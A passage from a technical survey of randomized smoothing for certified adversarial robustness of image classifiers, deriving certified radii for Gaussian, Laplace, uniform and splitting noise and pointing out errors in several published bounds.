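- **ℓ1:** the ℓ2 norm of a vector is never larger than its ℓ1 norm, and the two are equal when only one entry is non-zero. The ℓ1 radius is therefore also σΦ⁻¹(p).
- **ℓ∞:** the ℓ2 norm is at most √d times the ℓ∞ norm, with equality when every entry has the same size. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

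The ℓ1 radius R and the ℓ∞ radius R/√d are both tight for Gaussian noise. An attacker who changes a single entry by more than R, or every entry by more than R/√d, can defeat some classifier that has top-class probability p.

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the ℓ∞ radius is about 0.012 (three brightness levels) for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, and 0.0017 (less than half a level) for an ImageNet image. Using a different noise cannot remove this dependence on dimension. Yang and colleagues prove that for large d, smoothing methods that use only the class probabilities under noise cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii of larger order than 1/√d.

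### A second proof, from the slope of the smoothed score

The radius can also be derived by bounding how fast the smoothed probability changes as the input moves. Let h be any function of the input with values from 0 to 1, and let h̄(x) be its average over Gaussian noise around x. If h is 1 where f returns the winning class and 0 elsewhere, h̄(x) is the top-class probability. Two groups independently proved in 2019 that Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, so moving the input by a distance r changes it by at most r/σ.

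The proof by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, has three steps:

1. Differentiate the Gaussian average. The slope of h̄ in a direction u of length 1 is the average of h(x + ε)(u·ε), divided by σ².
2. Fix the average of h at p and look for the h with the steepest slope. It should equal 1 where u·ε is largest and 0 elsewhere, since moving any of its weight to points with smaller u·ε would lower the slope. This is a half-space again, and its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density.
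3. Apply the chain rule. The slope of Φ⁻¹(h̄) is the slope of h̄ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The density cancels, so the slope is at most 1/σ.

Adding up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ gives

Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ,

which is the formula for β(p) with Φ⁻¹ applied to both sides.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ makes the certified radius much larger when p is close to 1. Without it, the bound must use the steepest slope that h̄ can have anywhere, which is about 0.4/σ, at p = 1/2. The resulting radius is about 2.5σ(p − 1/2), which never exceeds 1.25σ. (Salman and colleagues use a slope bound twice as large for this comparison, which halves the radius.) At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the plain bound certifies a radius of 0.61 and the transformed bound certifies 1.16. The transformed bound is better because it uses the fact that a probability close to 1 can fall only slowly at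 first. The worst-case plane is then far out in the tail of the noise, where the density is low, so a small shift moves little probability across it.

The slope in step 2 is the maximal growth rate for Gaussian noise, which is the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can gain probability as the noise begins to shift. Yang and colleagues generalized this argument to other densities, for which the growth rate is often easier to find than β(p).

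Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved the Lipschitz property differently in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. They replace the score h with a random yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability h, then apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to that answer. They needed a result for scores because they were certifying saliency maps, which rate how much each pixel influenced a classifier's decision. Two pixels' ratings are not probabilities of competing classes and need not sum to 1, but the Lipschitz property limits how much each can change, so a pixel rated far enough above another must stay above it.

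Statistical error was a serious obstacle in that application. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 ratings to estimate at once. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the error bound on each rating was 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using 8,192 copies reduced it to 0.031. Even then, ordinary averaged saliency maps received no useful certificate. Levine and colleagues obtained useful certificates by setting the highest-rated pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

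### The earlier, looser bounds

The closed form makes it possible to measure how much smaller the earlier radii from differential privacy and the Rényi divergence were.

Lecuyer and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the pixels of an image as the records in a private database. In their approach, a shift can multiply the probability of any class by at most a factor e^b and then add at most a small amount γ. The winner is safe if

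p₁ > e^(2b) p₂ + (1 + e^b)γ.

The factor e^b is squared because the winning class's probability may shrink by e^b while the rival's grows by e^b. For each b up to 1, a standard result on Gaussian noise in differential privacy gives the valid choice γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²b²/2‖δ‖₂²). The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖₂ that passes the test for some b. The privacy result is convenient but not exact, and the limit on b keeps the radius below about 0.57σ even if p is almost 1.

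Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions by the average of a power of their likelihood ratio. For Gaussian noise, the divergence of order α between the shifted and clean distributions is α‖δ‖₂²/2σ². Li and colleagues calculate the smallest divergence that could make another class win. Any shift whose divergence is below that value is safe, because running a classifier on the noise cannot increase the divergence. With two classes, the radius is the largest value over α > 1 of

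σ √( −(2/α) log( 2 [ (p^(1−α) + (1−p)^(1−α)) / 2 ]^(1/(1−α)) ) ).

Cohen and colleagues rederive this bound in an appendix but misprint the outer exponent as 1 − α. The correct exponent is 1/(1 − α), as in the original paper.

The table compares the three radii at σ = 0.5, with the rival at 1 − p.

| Bound | Summary of the likelihood ratio | Radius at p = 0.9 | Radius at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
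| Lecuyer and colleagues | A factor and an added amount | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | The average of one power of L | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Cohen and colleagues | The full distribution | 0.64 | 1.16 |

The differential-privacy radius is less than a third of the exact radius at p = 0.9 and less than a quarter at p = 0.99. The Rényi radius is about four fifths of the exact radius at both values of p. Rényi bounds remain in use because the divergences of independent noise sources add. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* uses this property to combine noise on many training examples with noise on the test input.

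### Why discarded samples break the formula

The derivation requires p to be the probability that the noisy input falls in a fixed region. Some systems discard certain noisy copies before the vote, such as those on which the network is not confident. The winning label's share of the remaining votes is then the probability that a copy is kept and receives that label, divided by the probability that a copy is kept. The numerator is the probability of a fixed region, but the denominator also changes when the input moves, so using this ratio as p in σΦ⁻¹(p) can certify shifts that change the prediction.

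Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy point only if it is below −1 or above 1, and the classifier labels the two sides 0 and 1. For an input at −0.1, label 0 has a share of about 0.576 of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. Without a filter, a shift of 0.1 could lower a probability of 0.576 to no lower than 0.536. With the filter, the same shift lowers the share to 0.5, because the remaining votes come from the tails, where a small shift changes the density by a large factor.

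Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of survivors between 1/2 and 1, some filter places the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. If the filter above kept only points less than −10 or greater than 10, an input about 0.11 from the boundary would have a 90% share, and the formula would certify a radius of 1.28. The share and σ alone therefore cannot give a radius that is valid for every filter.

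The repair is to divide by the number of all noisy copies, including the discarded ones. One can think of "discarded" as an additional class that f may return but that can never win. The probabilities of being kept with the winning label, s₁, and of being kept with the strongest rival label, s₂, are then ordinary probabilities of fixed regions, and the runner-up formula gives

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂)).

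Dividing every label's count by the same number keeps their order, so the system's predictions do not change. In the counterexample this radius is exactly 0.1. Suppose instead that a filter discards nine copies in ten, and the winner takes 90% of the remaining votes and a single rival takes 10%. Then s₁ = 0.09 and s₂ = 0.01. With σ = 0.5, the valid radius is 0.25, whereas using the shares of the remaining votes would give 0.64.

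In practice, the procedure needs a lower confidence bound on s₁ and an upper one on s₂. It can get the upper bound by bounding each rival's probability directly, or by bounding the combined probability of the winner and the discarded copies from below and subtracting that bound from 1. Khilji and colleagues compute both upper bounds from the same votes and use the smaller, so the repair requires no additional runs of the model.

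The share of survivors is still valid in some cases. If the filter keeps a fixed convex region, such as a box of allowed pixel values, the Gaussian formula holds for the share. For other filters, one can sometimes prove that the surviving noise never varies more in any direction than the original noise, wherever the input moves. The Rényi bound of Li and colleagues then applies to the share. Khilji and colleagues tested this on 2,000 images with σ = 0.25 and a filter designed to meet the condition. The Rényi bound correctly certified 892 images at radius 0.2 and 381 at radius 0.5, while the repaired formula certified 725 and none. The Rényi bound is looser, but it did better because it could be applied to the larger probability. Smoothing without a filter did better than both, with 948 images at radius 0.2 and 529 at radius 0.5.

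The misuse also occurs in published code. AuditVotes, a smoothing defence with a public image model, keeps only the noisy copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 0.9 and computes radii from the copies that remain. On the CIFAR-10 test set at radius 0.5, this calculation gave 60% certified accuracy. The corrected formula gave 32%, and the same model without a filter gave 39%. Khilji and colleagues then searched for label changes around 128 images chosen without reference to the model's output. For twelve images, they confirmed with fresh samples that the prediction changed inside the radius computed from the remaining copies.

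## Laplace noise: a likelihood ratio with flat stretches

Unlike Gaussian noise, Laplace noise makes L constant over whole regions, so the worst-case classifier may have to split ties. For a shift along one axis, it must do so whenever p is high enough for a certificate.

Laplace noise with scale λ has independent entries, each with density exp(−|z|/λ)/2λ. An entry has mean 0, average absolute size λ and standard deviation √2·λ. For an input with d entries, the density is

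q(z) = (2λ)^(−d) exp(−‖z‖₁/λ).

The Laplace density depends on the ℓ1 norm of the noise, whereas the Gaussian density depends on the squared ℓ2 norm, so it is natural to certify Laplace smoothing against ℓ1 perturbations.

### Where the ratio is flat

Dividing the shifted density by the clean one gives

log L(z) = (‖z‖₁ − ‖z − δ‖₁)/λ.

By the triangle inequality, this always lies between −‖δ‖₁/λ and ‖δ‖₁/λ. The Gaussian ratio has no such limits.

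Each entry of δ contributes the term (|zᵢ| − |zᵢ − δᵢ|)/λ to L. If δᵢ is positive, this term equals −δᵢ/λ when zᵢ is below 0, rises linearly as zᵢ goes from 0 to δᵢ, and stays at δᵢ/λ from there on. L reaches its maximum when zᵢ lies at or beyond δᵢ for every nonzero δᵢ. If δ has k nonzero entries, then under the clean noise L equals its maximum with probability 2^(−k) exp(−‖δ‖₁/λ) and its minimum with probability 2^(−k).

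The distribution of L therefore has both point masses and a continuous part. Teng, Lee and Yuan derived the exact ℓ1 certificate in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates* (2019) using hypothesis tests, as Cohen and colleagues had done for Gaussian noise.

### The worst-case probability for a shift along one axis

Suppose the shift changes only the first entry, by r > 0. The other entries then cancel from L, and the first entry divides the noise into three regions.

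| Region | Clean probability | Shifted probability | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: z₁ ≤ 0 | 1/2 | ½e^(−r/λ) | e^(−r/λ) |
| B: 0 < z₁ < r | ½(1 − e^(−r/λ)) | ½(1 − e^(−r/λ)) | rises from e^(−r/λ) to e^(r/λ) |
| C: z₁ ≥ r | ½e^(−r/λ) | 1/2 | e^(r/λ) |

The worst-case classifier fills A first, then B from left to right, then C. The region where it stops depends on p, so β(p) has three formulas.

- **p up to 1/2.** The winning class fits inside A, where every unit of clean probability becomes e^(−r/λ) units after the shift. Hence β(p) = p·e^(−r/λ).
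- **p from 1/2 to 1 − ½e^(−r/λ).** The winning class covers A and the part of B up to some point a. The region z₁ ≤ a has clean probability 1 − ½e^(−a/λ), which equals p when a = −λ log(2(1 − p)). After the shift its probability is ½e^((a−r)/λ), so β(p) = e^(−r/λ)/(4(1 − p)).
- **p from 1 − ½e^(−r/λ) upward.** The other classes now have only part of C. Their clean probability 1 − p grows by the full factor e^(r/λ), so β(p) = 1 − e^(r/λ)(1 − p).

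For r = λ, the boundaries between these ranges are at p = 0.5 and p = 0.816. A top-class probability of 0.4 can fall to 0.15, one of 0.7 to 0.31, and one of 0.9 to 0.73.

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same result by finding the best of the straight lines that lie below β, the form that uses the average of (t − L)₊. But its statement of the result has only two ranges of p and extends the middle formula to every p below 1/2, where it is too high. At p = 0.2 and a shift of almost zero, the formula gives 0.31, although no worst case can exceed p. The error does not affect the paper's radius, which depends only on p above 1/2. It would matter to anyone who used the formula for a winner with less than half the votes, or for a safety filter with a low threshold.

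### The ℓ1 radius

After the shift, A and B together are the points to the left of the new centre of the noise, so their combined probability is 1/2 whatever r is. It follows that β(p) exceeds 1/2 exactly when p exceeds the clean probability of A and B, which is 1 − ½e^(−r/λ). Solving for r gives

R = −λ log(2(1 − p)).

By a theorem of Teng, Lee and Yuan, as Yang and colleagues restate it, if the winning class has probability p > 1/2, no perturbation with ℓ1 norm below R = λ log(1/(2(1 − p))) changes the smoothed prediction. For p = 0.9 and λ = 1, R = log 5, or about 1.61.

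Each tenfold cut in 1 − p, the share of other answers, adds 2.3λ to the radius. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.99 raises the radius from 1.61λ to 3.91λ, a factor of 2.4, while the Gaussian radius grows by a factor of 1.8. The Laplace radius is therefore more sensitive than the Gaussian radius to the number of samples. If the classifier assigns the same class to all of 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound of 0.99993 on p gives a radius of 8.9λ, or 6.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.8 for Gaussian noise. If it assigns the same class to all of 100 copies, the Laplace radius is 2.0λ.

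#### The same radius from the growth rate

Yang and colleagues also derive R from the maximal rate at which a region's probability can grow as the noise moves. When the noise starts to move along the first axis, its density rises at a relative rate of 1/λ where z₁ > 0 and falls at the same rate where z₁ < 0. A region of probability u ≤ 1/2 grows fastest, at the rate u/λ, if it lies entirely in the rising half. Because this rate is proportional to u, the probability grows at most exponentially. The total probability of the other classes starts at 1 − p, so it cannot reach 1/2 until e^(r/λ) = 1/(2(1 − p)), and solving for r gives the formula for R.

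The rate u/λ is exact only up to u = 1/2. A larger region must include points from the falling half, which lowers its best rate to (1 − u)/λ. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) applies Laplace smoothing to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels containing the right one with a stated probability. The paper uses u/λ for every u, so its bound lets a smoothed score rise by a factor of at most e^(r/λ). That bound is valid but can be useless for high scores. For a score of 0.7 and a shift of λ/2, it allows a rise to 1.15, which is no restriction, while the exact limit is 0.82.

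### Why an axis is the worst direction

So far δ has changed a single entry. An ℓ1 certificate must also cover an attacker who spreads the same total change over many entries, and Laplace noise is not rotationally symmetric. We can handle this case by changing the entries one at a time.

Let F be the distribution function of one-dimensional Laplace noise with scale 1, so that F(a) is ½e^a for a ≤ 0 and 1 − ½e^(−a) for a > 0. The three formulas for β(p) are then a single one:

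β(p) = F(F⁻¹(p) − r/λ).

It has the same form as the Gaussian result, with F in place of Φ, and the form carries over to other log-concave noise with independent entries. Now take any shift δ and apply it in steps:

1. Move the first entry by δ₁. The bound for a single axis holds for every base classifier, so the winning class keeps a probability p′ with F⁻¹(p′) ≥ F⁻¹(p) − |δ₁|/λ. The sign of δ₁ makes no difference because the noise is symmetric.
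2. Treat the new point as the starting input, with p′ as its top-class probability, and move the second entry by δ₂. This lowers F⁻¹ by at most another |δ₂|/λ. Because β never decreases in p, a lower bound on p′ is enough.
3. Continue through all the entries. The losses add up, and after the last step F⁻¹ has fallen by at most ‖δ‖₁/λ.

The result is the largest loss that any shift of ℓ1 length ‖δ‖₁ can cause, and a shift along one axis attains it. Therefore, no shift with ℓ1 length less than R can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

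For p = 0.9, λ = 1 and δ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), shifting one coordinate at a time lowers the guaranteed probability from 0.9 to 0.835, then to 0.728 and finally to 0.552. A shift of 1.5 along one axis gives the same final value, 1 − 0.1·e^1.5 ≈ 0.552.

The steps usually overstate the loss from a spread-out shift, because no single classifier is the worst case for every step. Splitting a total shift of 1.5 equally between two entries leaves the winning class with a probability of at least 0.606, not 0.552. An attacker who splits the shift this way needs a total of 1.96 to defeat a classifier with p = 0.9, compared with 1.61 along one axis. The set of safe shifts therefore extends beyond the ℓ1 ball of radius R everywhere except at the ball's corners, which lie on the axes.

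Yang and colleagues give a shorter argument for the same conclusion. The rate at which a fixed region gains probability is linear in the direction of the shift. A linear function on the ℓ1 ball is largest at a corner, so only the axis directions need checking at each point along the shift.

### Ties and the choice of worst-case classifier

Gaussian noise has a single worst-case half-space for each shift, but Laplace noise can have infinitely many worst-case classifiers. Take p = 0.9, λ = 1 and r = 1 along the first axis. Region C has clean probability 0.184. Since L is constant on C, assigning any part of C with clean probability 0.1 to the other classes gives a worst case. One such part is the half-space z₁ ≥ 1.61. Another is the 54% of C where the second entry of the noise lies below a suitable cutoff. Either choice lowers the winning class's probability to 0.73.

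The half-space z₁ < 1.61 is the most useful choice because it is a worst case for every r along this axis, not just for r = 1. That is why the losses in the argument above add up without any gap when all the movement is along one axis. The half-space also proves that the radius is tight, because its two classes tie at a shift of 1.61 and the smoothed prediction changes beyond that. At r = 1.61 exactly, the other classes must fill all of C, so there is no longer a choice of worst case.

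Ties can also cause trouble for general-purpose software. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) computes radii numerically for any continuous noise density, and its theorem requires a threshold t at which P(L ≤ t) equals p exactly. When the shift is along an axis and has length at most R, no such threshold exists, because p falls inside the jump caused by region C. A threshold does exist for any longer shift along an axis, so a numerical search can still approach R from above. The radii computed for Laplace noise closely follow the exact ℓ1 curve.

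### The differential-privacy radius and its slack

Laplace noise is a standard tool of differential privacy because of the limits on L. They imply that a shift δ can change the probability of any event by at most a factor e^(‖δ‖₁/λ). In the test of Lecuyer and colleagues, this corresponds to b = ‖δ‖₁/λ with no added amount γ. The winner is then safe if p > e^(2b)(1 − p), which gives the radius

(λ/2) log(p/(1 − p)).

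At p = 0.9, the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of λ log 3, or about 1.10λ, while the exact radius is about 1.61λ. Hong and colleagues accordingly classify this bound as loose and the bound of Teng, Lee and Yuan as strictly tight.

The slack comes from applying the factor twice. For p = 0.9 and a shift of 1.10λ, the factor is 3, so the test's lower bound for the winner and its upper bound for the rival are both 0.3, which is a tie. But the probabilities of two classes sum to 1, so if the rival has at most 0.3, the winner has at least 0.7. The winner's probability cannot fall by a factor of 3, because L is at its minimum only on region A, which has clean probability 1/2, while the winner's region has clean probability 0.9.

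We can remove the slack without any new fact about the noise by applying the factor only to the other classes and assigning the remaining probability to the winner. The other classes' total probability stays below 1/2 as long as e^(‖δ‖₁/λ)(1 − p) < 1/2, and solving this for ‖δ‖₁ gives the exact radius R. This is also the quickest proof that R is valid in every direction. We still need the table of regions to show that R cannot be improved, because it shows that, along an axis, region C is just large enough for the other classes' total probability to grow by the full factor.

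Using the cruder test reduces the certified radius by −(λ/2) log(4p(1 − p)). This reduction is negligible for p close to 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, where the ratio of the privacy radius to the exact radius falls towards 1/2. At p = 0.99, the privacy radius is 2.30λ and the exact radius is 3.91λ.

#### With a separate bound on the runner-up

The privacy test does better when there are more than two classes and we have separate probability bounds, p₁ for the winner and p₂ for every rival. A rival's probability can still grow by the full factor e^(r/λ). If p₁ is at most 1/2, the winner fits inside region A, so its probability can shrink by the same factor. Both changes can happen together because the remaining classes' probabilities can adjust to keep the total at 1. The privacy radius (λ/2) log(p₁/p₂) is then exact. In the earlier example, where the winning class has probability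 0.45 and eleven others have 0.05 each, the radius is 1.10λ.

If p₁ is above 1/2, the winner's region extends into B and its worst case follows the middle formula. The condition β(p₁) + β(1 − p₂) > 1 becomes e^(−r/λ)/(4(1 − p₁)) > e^(r/λ)p₂, and the exact radius is

R = (λ/2) log(1/(4(1 − p₁)p₂)).

With p₂ = 1 − p₁ this is the two-class radius again. *TSS* (2020), which certifies classifiers against image transformations, gives −λ log(1 − p₁ + p₂) for one-dimensional Laplace noise when p₁ > 1/2 > p₂. This formula comes from using the expression 1 − e^(r/λ)(1 − p₁) for the winner even where the middle formula applies. That expression is never too high, so the radius is safe, but the radius is exact only when p₂ = 1 − p₁.

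The table gives the three radii in units of λ.

| Winner p₁ | Rival p₂ | Privacy test | *TSS* | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 2.12 | 2.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

### Perturbations in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms

An ℓ∞ attacker can change each of the d entries by r, which makes the ℓ1 norm of the shift d·r. Converting the ℓ1 certificate therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of only R/d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so with p = 0.9 and λ = 1 this radius is about 0.0005.

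Yang and colleagues obtain a much larger radius by working with the ℓ∞ norm directly. When every entry begins to move upward, the density at z changes at a relative rate of 1/λ times the number of positive entries minus the number of negative ones. The region that grows fastest collects the points with the most positive entries. Each sign is a fair coin toss, so the growth rate is an average over a binomial distribution, and for large d the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. The certified radius is then about

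λΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

In the example this is 0.023, or 44 times the converted value. A shift spread evenly over the image can have an ℓ1 norm of about 71 before it could change the prediction, while a shift of 1.61 in a single entry could be enough. The flat stretches have no practical effect here, since L is at either limit with probability at most 2^(−3072).

Yang and colleagues' table of radii has no entry for Laplace noise under ℓ2 perturbations. One difficulty is that the worst direction depends on p. For large d, a shift along one axis can change the prediction at length −λ log(2(1 − p)), and a shift spread evenly over all entries can change it at length about λΦ⁻¹(p). The axis shift is the shorter of the two only when p is below about 0.725. Shifts in other directions may be shorter than both.

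Their growth-rate method nevertheless gives a simple bound that does not shrink with dimension. In a direction u of ℓ2 length 1, the density at z changes at the relative rate Σ uᵢ·sign(zᵢ)/λ. Under the clean noise this quantity has mean 0 and variance 1/λ², whatever the direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the growth of a region of probability v to √(v(1 − v))/λ. Adding up the time needed to grow from 1 − p to 1/2 gives a valid ℓ2 radius of

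λ arcsin(2p − 1).

At p = 0.9, the arcsine bound gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.93λ. Converting the ℓ1 certificate to ℓ2 for a CIFAR-10 image would give R/√d, or 0.029λ. Because the evenly spread shift succeeds at about 1.28λ when d is large, the true ℓ2 radius at p = 0.9 then lies between 0.93λ and about 1.28λ. The arcsine bound becomes weak near p = 1 because it never exceeds 1.57λ.

In high dimensions, Laplace noise certifies smaller ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii than Gaussian noise with the same p and standard deviation. Laplace noise with scale λ has a standard deviation of √2·λ, so its ℓ2 radius of λΦ⁻¹(p) is about 71% of the Gaussian radius, and the ℓ∞ radii have the same ratio. With p = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ℓ∞ radius for a CIFAR-10 image is about two brightness levels under Laplace noise and three under Gaussian noise.

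## Uniform noise and other noise with independent coordinates

With uniform noise, we can find the worst case by measuring how much two cubes overlap. Each entry of the noise is independent and uniform between −λ and λ, so the noisy points are uniformly distributed over a cube of half-width λ around the input, with density (2λ)^(−d). Shifting the input by δ moves this cube without changing its size.

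### The uncovered part of the cube

The likelihood ratio L takes only three values. It is 0 in the part of the clean cube that the shifted cube no longer covers, 1 where the cubes overlap, and infinite in the part of the shifted cube that lies outside the clean one. The worst-case classifier returns the winning class on the uncovered part first, because those points supply clean probability and no shifted probability. It takes the rest of p from the overlap, where each unit of clean probability is still one unit after the shift. Outside the clean cube it returns another class. If u is the share of the clean cube that the shift uncovers, then

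β(p) = p − u, or 0 if p is less than u.

The prediction holds when u < p − 1/2, so it remains to find the shift of a given size that uncovers the most. In each coordinate, two intervals of length 2λ overlap over a length of 2λ − |δᵢ|. Multiplying over the coordinates gives

u = 1 − (1 − |δ₁|/2λ)(1 − |δ₂|/2λ) … (1 − |δ_d|/2λ),

provided that no entry of δ is larger than 2λ.

#### The ℓ1 radius and its ceiling

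Lee and colleagues find the worst ℓ1 shift by comparing two entries at a time. For any a and b that are not negative, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − (a + b) + ab, which is at least 1 − (a + b). Moving the whole change into one entry therefore never increases the overlap. The worst shift of ℓ1 length r lies along an axis and uncovers a share r/2λ of the cube, so the radius is

R = 2λ(p − 1/2).

For p = 0.9 and λ = 1, R = 0.8. A shift of 0.5 along one axis leaves the winning class with a probability of at least 0.65. Splitting that shift equally between two coordinates raises this lower bound to 0.666.

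This radius cannot exceed λ, even if p = 1. Every noisy copy lands inside the cube, so a unanimous vote gives no information about f outside it. There, f could return another class everywhere, and a shift of λ along an axis moves half of the noise outside the cube. Since uniform noise has standard deviation λ/√3, the maximum radius is about 1.73 standard deviations, less than half of what 100,000 unanimous votes certify under Gaussian or Laplace noise. Lee and colleagues judged the radius inadequate for this reason and ran no experiments with it, but Yang and colleagues later found that uniform noise gave the best ℓ1 certified accuracy of the noises they tried.

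Because R is linear in p, it depends little on the number of samples. A unanimous vote of 100 samples certifies a radius of 0.87λ, and a unanimous vote of 100,000 adds only 0.13λ. Under Laplace noise, the same increase in samples more than quadruples the radius.

If p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's probability and p₂ is an upper bound on every rival's, the condition β(p₁) + β(1 − p₂) > 1 becomes u < (p₁ − p₂)/2, and the ℓ1 radius is λ(p₁ − p₂). In the earlier example, where the winner has probability 0.45 and eleven rivals have 0.05 each, the radius is 0.4λ.

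#### The ℓ∞ radius

An attacker with a limit r on the ℓ∞ norm uncovers the most by changing every entry by r, which leaves an overlap of (1 − r/2λ)^d. The radius is then

R = 2λ(1 − (3/2 − p)^(1/d)).

For large d this is close to (2λ/d) log(1/(3/2 − p)), or 1.02λ/d at p = 0.9. Yang and colleagues simplify it further to (2λ/d)(p − 1/2), which is accurate only for p near 1/2. At p = 0.9 this gives 0.8λ/d, which is safe but about a fifth too low.

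Uniform noise is nearly useless against ℓ∞ attacks on images. With p = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the certified radius for a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.07 of a brightness level, compared with three levels for Gaussian noise. The radii differ because a statistical test detects a shift more easily under uniform noise when the number of entries d is large. Under uniform noise, a single entry outside the range of the clean noise proves that a shift has occurred. Each entry lands there with probability r/2λ, so the chance that at least one of d entries does is roughly dr/2λ, and r must shrink as 1/d to keep it constant. A single Gaussian entry gives only weak evidence of a shift, which grows with r². The evidence from d entries therefore grows with dr², and r needs to shrink only as 1/√d.

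The ℓ2 radius of uniform noise also shrinks with dimension. At p = 0.9 and large d, it lies between 0.80λ/√d and 1.02λ/√d. The lower bound follows from the ℓ1 certificate, and the upper bound is the ℓ2 length at which a shift spread evenly across the coordinates can change the prediction.

### Splitting noise

The guarantee for uniform noise relies on independent entries, so the number of possible noise vectors grows exponentially with d, and a program can only sample them. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) obtain the same ℓ1 guarantee from noise whose entries may depend on each other in any way, which lets them replace sampling with an exact count.

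Their noise is not additive. It hides the exact value of each entry and reveals only which part of the range it lies in. For inputs with entries between 0 and 1, and λ of at least 1/2, it works as follows:

1. For each entry, draw a divider uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If the divider is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two parts. Replace the entry with the midpoint of the part that contains it.
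3. If the divider is 1 or more, replace the entry with 1/2, which reveals nothing about it.

An entry of 0.3 becomes 0.25 if the divider is at 0.5, and 0.6 if the divider is at 0.2. When λ is below 1/2, there are more dividers, spaced 2λ apart.

The proof of the guarantee uses the same dividers for x and x + δ. The two noisy versions of entry i differ only if a divider falls between xᵢ and xᵢ + δᵢ, which has probability at most |δᵢ|/2λ. The probability that this happens in at least one entry is at most the sum of these bounds, ‖δ‖₁/2λ. Otherwise the two noisy images are identical and f gives the same answer for both. So no class's probability can change by more than ‖δ‖₁/2λ, which is also the limit for uniform noise. The proof doesn't require independence because it only adds probabilities.

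#### Making it deterministic

Image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so dividers only need to be placed halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves 510λ possible positions for each divider. Independent dividers would give (510λ)^d combinations. Levine and Feizi instead choose a fixed offset for each entry before training and draw one position for the whole image. Each divider is that position plus the entry's offset, wrapping around at 2λ. Every divider is still uniform, as the proof requires, but there are only 510λ noise patterns in total, so a program can run f on all of them and calculate the class probabilities exactly.

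At the highest noise level in the experiments, λ is about 6.06, which gives 3,091 patterns. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples. The certificate has no failure probability α. It can also use the exact probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the winning class and the runner-up to give a radius of λ(p₁ − p₂), so it can certify an input whose winning class has less than half the votes. It covers only perturbed images whose pixels also take one of the 256 levels, which are the only levels a standard image file can hold.

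The offsets are needed because, at λ = 6.06, a single shared divider would hide the whole image in about 92% of patterns by turning every entry into 1/2. With varied offsets, each pattern keeps some information about roughly 8% of the entries. Three random choices of offsets gave certified accuracies within 0.65 percentage points of each other, so the exact choice matters little.

The guarantee for independent additive noise doesn't hold when all entries share one random draw. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two entries and λ = 0.5. Let f return the winning class when the first noisy entry exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels from the difference, so this class has probability 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and probability 0 at (0.6, 0.4). The ℓ1 distance is 0.4, and the guarantee would allow the probability to change by at most 0.4. Under splitting noise with one shared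 divider, the two inputs become different noisy images only when the divider falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. This has probability 0.4, so the guarantee holds.

The limit of ‖δ‖₁/2λ is the best possible for splitting noise, but the radius derived from it isn't always tight. Suppose every entry shares one divider and λ = 2, so that f receives the same blank image for three quarters of the patterns. If p = 0.8, f must return the winning class on the blank image. Those votes alone secure the prediction at every input, but the certified radius is only 1.2.

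#### Results

The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Levine and Feizi measured across 15 noise levels and two training methods for each noise.

| ℓ1 radius | Uniform noise | Deterministic splitting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

At moderate noise levels, most of the improvement came from exact counting, since splitting noise with independent random dividers did about as well as uniform noise. At high noise levels, even this random version was well ahead of uniform noise, because its noisy images are easier to classify. With uniform noise at λ = 1.5, two thirds of noisy pixel values land between −0.5 and 1.5 whatever the original value was. The network has to learn that this whole range is uninformative, whereas under splitting noise only the value 1/2 is. Adding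 a denoising network did not close the gap. At the lowest noise level the two methods were nearly equal, and exact counting helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

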